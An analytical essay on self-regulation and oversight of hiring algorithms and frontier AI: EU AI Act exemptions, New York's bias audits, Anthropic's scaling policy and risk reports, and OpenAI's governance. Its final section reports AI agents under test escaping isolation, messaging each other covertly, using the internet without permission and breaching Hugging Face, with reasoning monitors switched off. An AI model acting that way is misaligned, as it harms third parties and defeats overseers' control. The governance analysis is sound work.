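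The original list of required information, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included "a short summary of the grounds" for treating the system as not high-risk. A provider now has to name only the condition it relies on. A journalist who looks up the program that condenses applications could learn that its maker considers it preparatory, but not why. An authority can request the full reasoning, but the journalist would have to persuade it to do so. The change seems to save the provider little work, since it must still write the full assessment and the summary needed only a few sentences.

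The simplified documentation is easier to defend. A company with fifteen employees should not need the paperwork of a large manufacturer, and the legal standard for the system itself stays the same. But internal control consists largely of examining documents, so less detailed documents give the company, and any authority that later asks to see them, less to examine.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, criticised the package from the opposite direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. She is right that self-assessment will work much as before once it starts. But the delay matters for people who apply for jobs in 2027, because the companies that score their CVs will not yet have to assess their tools under the Act.

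### New York's bias audits

New York City regulates the same kind of software differently. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in older industries.

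The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

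The city's rules apply to a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. This means the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

Suppose two shops license the same scoring tool. One gives the score a weight of 50%, an interview 30% and references 20%, while the other gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and references 30%. Only the first shop needs an audit. The weights are internal to each shop, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the managers follow them. A manager who calls the score just one factor among many may well believe it, even if she never interviews anyone with a low score.

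If neither shop publishes an audit or a notice, only the first has broken the law, but an applicant, journalist or researcher cannot tell from a shop's website which kind it is.

### The search for audits

Wright and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Null Compliance* when they tried to measure how well the law was working. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as job seekers would. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, plus popular internship providers and employers from a pilot study. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed.

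The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so these numbers do not give a compliance rate. The 18 employers that published audits would represent full compliance if they were the only ones using covered tools, but only 10% compliance if 180 employers were. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no sign of compliance but cannot conclude that anyone broke the law.

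They give seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. It may send notices by email or post, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Or it may have put the document somewhere hard to find. Only some of these are violations.

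Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but the researchers could not check because they had no power to inspect the employers' hiring procedures. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere, which suggests that the law changed some behaviour that a count of audits would not show.

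Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in *New York City AI Law*, an article from the human resources association SHRM. She said the low compliance did not surprise her because employers had such wide discretion. She is right about the discretion, but it also means the study cannot show whether compliance was low.

The study was early and its sample leaned towards professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. But published audits remained scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all published audit reports up to early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, and found 44.

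The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.80. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

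Employers have a financial reason to hide bad audit results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows unequal treatment could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer that breaking the city's law risks less money than publishing the audit. Luhmann's theory also fits this behavior, but self-interest explains it just as well.

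### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that his office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked on employers.

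The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Even a good helpline would have received few calls, because an applicant who gets no notice has no particular reason to think that software rejected her.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one violation. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the two groups conducted their reviews. The law's vague coverage test is only part of the problem, and a more careful regulator could have found more under the existing rules.

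Still, the auditors found only potential violations. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. Outsiders have the least information in those cases.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made thirteen recommendations and the city promised improvements. DLA Piper expected employers to face stricter enforcement. That would help most if the department started asking employers which tools they use and how much weight they give each one. Wright and colleagues found nothing in the law that lets the department open such investigations without a complaint, so it might have to depend on employers' cooperation. Stricter enforcement would also not change the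 test for which tools the law covers.

Wright and colleagues suggest defining coverage by what a tool does. Any software that reduces applicants to a score or ranking would then need an audit, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. The AI Act is closer to this approach because its list refers to a system's intended purpose. It also doesn't allow exemptions for systems that profile people, so it would cover the scoring tool at both employers.

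The EU database also partly remedies null compliance. A provider that claims an exemption has to leave a public record of the claim, so outsiders can distinguish it from a provider that has done nothing. The loss of the summary of reasons is therefore more regrettable. The remedy is only partial because providers that think their products fall outside the listed areas register nothing, and police, migration and border systems go into a non-public part of the database.

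### How much a certificate proves

A simple calculation shows how much a buyer can learn from a certificate under each kind of scheme. All the inputs are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 600 comply with the law. Companies certify 95% of the compliant systems, or 570. Through error, optimism or dishonesty, they also certify 80% of the other 400, or 320. Of the 890 certified systems, 570 comply, so a certified system has a 64% chance of being compliant, compared with 60% for a system picked at random from all 1,000.

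Suppose instead that an outside checker issues the certificates and passes only 10% of the 400 non-compliant systems. Then 40 certificates are undeserved, and the probability that a certified system complies rises to 570/610, or 0.93.

The improvement comes entirely from rejecting more bad systems. A certificate multiplies the odds of compliance by the share of good systems that get one, divided by the share of bad systems that get one. If almost every system gets a certificate, having one barely changes the odds, even if every good system has one. Here the odds start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. Self-certification multiplies them by 95/80, or about 1.2, and the checker multiplies them by 95/10, or 9.5.

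Self-certification can look much better under different assumptions. If the threat of fines made companies certify only 30% of their non-compliant systems, a certified system would comply with probability 0.83, even without a checker. This is the best argument for the European approach, but the threat is believable only if authorities catch enough false declarations. If 90% of all systems complied, a self-certified system would comply with probability 0.91, but the buyer could have been 90% confident without the certificate. The checker's 10% is also an assumption, and a checker that depends on the companies for its income might pass far more non-compliant systems.

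The calculation also assumes that every system enters the scheme. Suppose the companies behind 200 of the non-compliant systems decide that the law does not cover them. The other 200 non-compliant systems still receive 160 self-issued certificates, and the probability that a certified system complies rises from 0.64 to 0.78, although no system has improved. New York's published audits may look so favourable for a similar reason.

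An outside checker would not solve this problem. It would issue 20 undeserved certificates and the probability would reach 0.97, but the same 200 systems would go unexamined because their makers had exempted them. To find those systems, a regulator has to inspect companies that say the law does not apply to them.

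## Anthropic's assessment of its own models' risks

Legislators in Europe and New York write the rules that companies apply to themselves, but Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also writes its own rules for the gravest dangers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, no company had published such a framework before. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

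### Thresholds and who applies them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on four capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one if it could give significant help to people with basic technical training, and the other if it could replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to invent a new weapon. A third covers AI systems with so much access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

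The threshold for automated research has caused the most argument. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' usual progress in one. Progress compounds, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold improvement, not 18-fold.

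For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, the more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry. Once research is largely automated, for example, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Under the industry recommendations, a company should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

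Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses how dangerous its own models are and whether its safeguards are adequate.

| Function | Who performs it under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Classifying the model | Anthropic |
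| Producing the evidence | Anthropic's experts, sometimes with outside testers |
| Judging compliance | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Imposing a consequence | The same two people, who decide on development and release |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of the company's directors. The Trust comes closer to an external check than anyone else in the table. It can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

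Otherwise, Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important evidence. Insiders normally decide whether both conditions are met. The policy also calls for an outside firm to do a review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

### Seven revisions and a rewrite

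Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had made seven other revisions by July 2026. The table lists the most important changes.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; a general case for safety instead of preset tests | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; internal critique and outside advice on assessments | Tighter |
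| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Plans and industry recommendations instead of a promise to hold back unsafe models; risk reports | Replaced |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower definition of accelerated research; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted report; duty to disclose redactions | Mixed |

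In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and then doubled the interval between rounds. Anthropic (2026), in its notes on the revisions, explains that the extra days improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. That is plausible, and outsiders probably wouldn't have known about the delay if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. But Anthropic set the new interval itself after missing the deadline.

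Anthropic changed the security standard in 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around its safeguards. The argument may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic corrected the standard or lowered it to a level it could meet.

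Version 3.0 changed the policy the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3.0 because of a collective action problem: if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but a company with close rivals will rarely have such evidence.

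GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it implies that the original commitment was weaker than it looked. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised them.

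Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold for automated research, which was full automation of entry-level research work. Under version 3.4, a model that did this could still fall short of the threshold, which now requires replacing the entire research staff or contributing to a doubling of progress. However, the regular risk reports now include the misalignment analysis that crossing the old threshold would have triggered.

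Anthropic narrowed the threshold again in July, one week before the date its August risk report covers. It clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It explained that the threshold should capture AI improving AI at an increasing pace, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic records changes in a public log, so outsiders can at least examine that reason.

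### Agreement on the risk, disagreement on the evidence

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By July 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low.

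In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm. Anthropic is less confident in some of the supporting claims. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training methods produced such misalignment, and only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent the resulting harm.

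Several moderately strong arguments can together support a confident conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two tests each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both tests may miss it for the same reason, and the second adds little evidence. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes among the report's limitations.

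METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

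This disagreement is serious even though both sides reached the same rating. Showing that a model can't cause serious harm doesn't show that it wouldn't try, and the argument will no longer hold once models become capable enough. A low-risk rating is also weak evidence if the same method would have given it to a dangerous model, just as a certificate that most bad systems receive barely changes the odds of compliance.

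Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic already had those examples, so it chose not to publish them rather than failing to notice them. The doubt about its methods is closer to Luhmann's problem, because a company can apply a test honestly without noticing what the test misses. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

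### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, and it expected Anthropic to make them.

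In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

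Although 1.97 is less than two, nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, and a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR therefore objected mainly to how Anthropic described a close call.

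METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

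The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

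Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

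Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models and an analysis of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

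The reason is credible, because rivals would want to know what makes Anthropic's research faster. It is also partly a safety reason, if one thinks AI development is already moving too fast. But the more AI speeds up research, the more useful the details are to competitors and the more the public needs them. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and disclose which kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

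### An admission to investors

Anthropic announced in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. In the original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

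A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast also makes sense when benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished.

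Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's choice of document suggests that the law affected what it disclosed and where. A company that hides a material risk from investors can face lawsuits, so the filing gave a fact about AI research a definite legal meaning, much as a contract does in Luhmann's theory. METR's investigation may also have contributed, since its results came out five days before the announcement. The public record does not show how much the law and the investigation each contributed.

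The practical effect is unclear. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Read literally, the rule might not apply if the company has met the threshold but no individual model has. Anthropic may not read it that way, since it said it was still "evaluating the implications" and has cooperated with reviews that this rule did not require. It has also kept the threshold where it was, and version 3.4 of the policy was still current on the page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December.

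### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The evidence has to come from inside the company because, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Models can rate far more work than people have time to read, but using them this way means that Anthropic's product helps measure its own importance.

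A rating model may share the habits of the model it is rating and mistake fluent text for leadership. It can rate only what somebody recorded. If a researcher thinks of an experiment on the way to work and asks Claude to run it, the record may contain one sentence from her and forty pages from Claude. The result also depends on what "led" means, and on whether a trivial task counts as much as an important one.

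Even a fairly accurate rater could overstate Claude's share of the work. Suppose it recognises 90% of the work that Claude led, but also credits Claude with 15% of the work that people led. If Claude's true share were 15%, the measured share would be 0.90 × 15% plus 0.15 × 85%, or about 26%.

The February figure is evidence against an error that large, because it could not have been below 1% if the rater had credited Claude with 15% of people's work. If the rater still falsely credited Claude with less than 1% of people's work in August, Claude's true share that month was at least about 25%, and higher if the rater missed some of Claude's work. The increase is therefore probably real, unless the rater, the records or the kind of work changed between February and August. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and by giving the same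 sample to another company's model.

Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research had become. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a related argument about the growth in Anthropic's code. Suppose a project takes five hours of coding and five hours of other work. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

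He also notes that Claude checked his mathematics and that no second person did. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models during the acceleration study, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. An evaluator who relies on Claude to analyse evidence about Claude loses some independence, even without taking money. This does not make the results wrong, and people can still check the calculations. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of its own risks. Such a review might catch a bad argument, but it is poor evidence that the model is trustworthy, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

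### The value of publishing

Critics could make most of these objections only because Anthropic published its policy, its revisions and its risk reports, and let METR see the private versions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists some of the alarming episodes that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A company that published less would have looked better. Similarly, the New York employers that published no audit looked no worse than employers the law did not cover.

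Amodei defended Anthropic more broadly in his reply to Calvin, arguing that it had accepted large commercial costs for safety, including those of strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model, and that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry. He also agreed that Anthropic had made some mistakes, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of its size did not face harsh criticism. The delay is evidence that an institution's own assessment can lead it to make a costly decision, although outsiders cannot tell how much the formal policy contributed to the delay.

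Publishing conclusions is less useful when readers have to trust the judgement behind them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement, and that companies do not yet make structured claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Anthropic could make one such claim without revealing how it trains its models. Before its next risk report, it could state publicly what result would lead it to rate the risk of misalignment as high, and let METR later check whether that result occurred.

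## OpenAI's board and safety committee

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a board that could overrule or dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 the board dismissed him.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a business that investors could buy into, with a cap on their profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, and the board's directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. A majority of the directors had to be independent, and the independent directors held no shares. Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting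 a seat on the board.

This design reduced the usual conflict of interest, because independent directors would not lose money by delaying a profitable model. But the board was still an internal check. It filled its own vacancies and got most of its information from the executives it supervised.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman. It said a review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (O'Brien, 2023), but gave no examples. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

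Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, joined the effort. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence against Altman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

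Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

Some people think staff and investors overrode a legitimate check. The board could legally dismiss Altman without anyone's consent, and those who forced it to back down had money at stake, since employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others think the directors made a badly explained decision that deserved to be reversed. The directors surprised the staff and the largest investor, and did not satisfy even the chief executive they had just appointed.

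Later evidence supports parts of both views. The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, and criticised the old directors for acting without a full inquiry. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back.

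Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. If this is true, the summary separates trust from safety more than it should, because a board cannot judge whether the company's models are safe if it cannot rely on what executives tell it. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying, drawing much of his evidence from Murati.

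The directors therefore seem to have withheld evidence from the people whose cooperation they needed. A fuller explanation might still have failed, given the share sale, but it would have given employees reasons to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and their own finances. The board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive was of little use unless enough people would work for the next one. Outside pressure also removed a limit on the company, the opposite of the effect Teubner hoped for.

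### A committee that can stop a release

In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it. The first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive would help review his own company's safety decisions. By September the committee had recommended changes to its own structure, and Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

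OpenAI then tried to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, can supervise charities, and they resisted. Under a compromise in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept control of it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* valued at $130 billion.

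The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025; California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The safety committee stays with the foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe all of the board's meetings. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

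| Power or duty | Who exercises it | What California's attorney general can do |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | Safety committee | Receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Appointing and removing the company's directors | Foundation's board | Receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint them |
| Considering only the mission on safety | Company's directors; committee members | Take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court |
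| Naming a second director who serves only the foundation | Foundation | Take a dispute to the same court |

The attorney general can defend the committee's authority but cannot exercise it. If the committee approves a dangerous model after an honest review, the memorandum gives California no power to reverse the decision. Some duties are also much easier to enforce than others. A court can count how many directors serve only the foundation, but it would struggle to determine whether a director was thinking about the share price when she approved a release.

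Ordinary users have even less power. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". So someone who thinks OpenAI has neglected its mission would normally have to persuade a state official to act.

### How independent the committee is

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. All of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the power to remove the company's directors rested mostly with those directors themselves. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who served only the foundation, and had not yet done so.

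The three people who joined Kolter on the committee in 2024 all serve on both boards. One of them, D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. The foundation also has an interest in the company's success, because its grants depend largely on the value of its shares in the company. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is meant to counter this, but larger grants are arguably part of the mission.

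Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. The delays are evidence that the committee's reviews affect decisions, but OpenAI has not explained what the committee was worried about or what changed during the delays.

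The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. His testimony fairly describes where the researchers work, but it is less reassuring about oversight, because the foundation is supposed to judge whether the company's safety work is good enough.

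OpenAI's written safety rules show a similar gap between what it promises and what outsiders can enforce. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework covers models it deploys internally and includes a commitment to stop development at critical levels of capability. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain criticised the second framework as weaker because it omits the commitment to stop and applies largely to models deployed outside the company. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for a violation of the second framework.

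Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separates the two roles more clearly. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors and have the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. This makes them more independent of management than most of OpenAI's foundation directors. The trustees can change the trust with the agreement of the board or the stockholders, but under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can overrule the trustees by changing it without their consent. OpenAI's investors had no such formal power that November and had to rely on pressure.

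### The warning signs before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

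In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage of an internal service. The security team treated the outage as a security incident, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not know what the messages meant or that the agents had a shared message board.

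Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

This resembles Luhmann's account of an organisation more than it resembles a cover-up. The company had the May observation but did not use it as a premise for the July decision. Staff treated the outage as a matter of credentials and software repairs, where cooperation between agents had no obvious place. OpenAI would also have benefited from noticing the danger, which counts against self-interest as the only explanation. However, *Not For Private Gain* reports that responders had already linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required", so at least some people saw part of the problem and judged it tolerable.

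OpenAI also disclosed that it did not run the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be slightly generous, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident, but it suggests that the main failure was not using the monitors on these tests, rather than lacking suitable technology.

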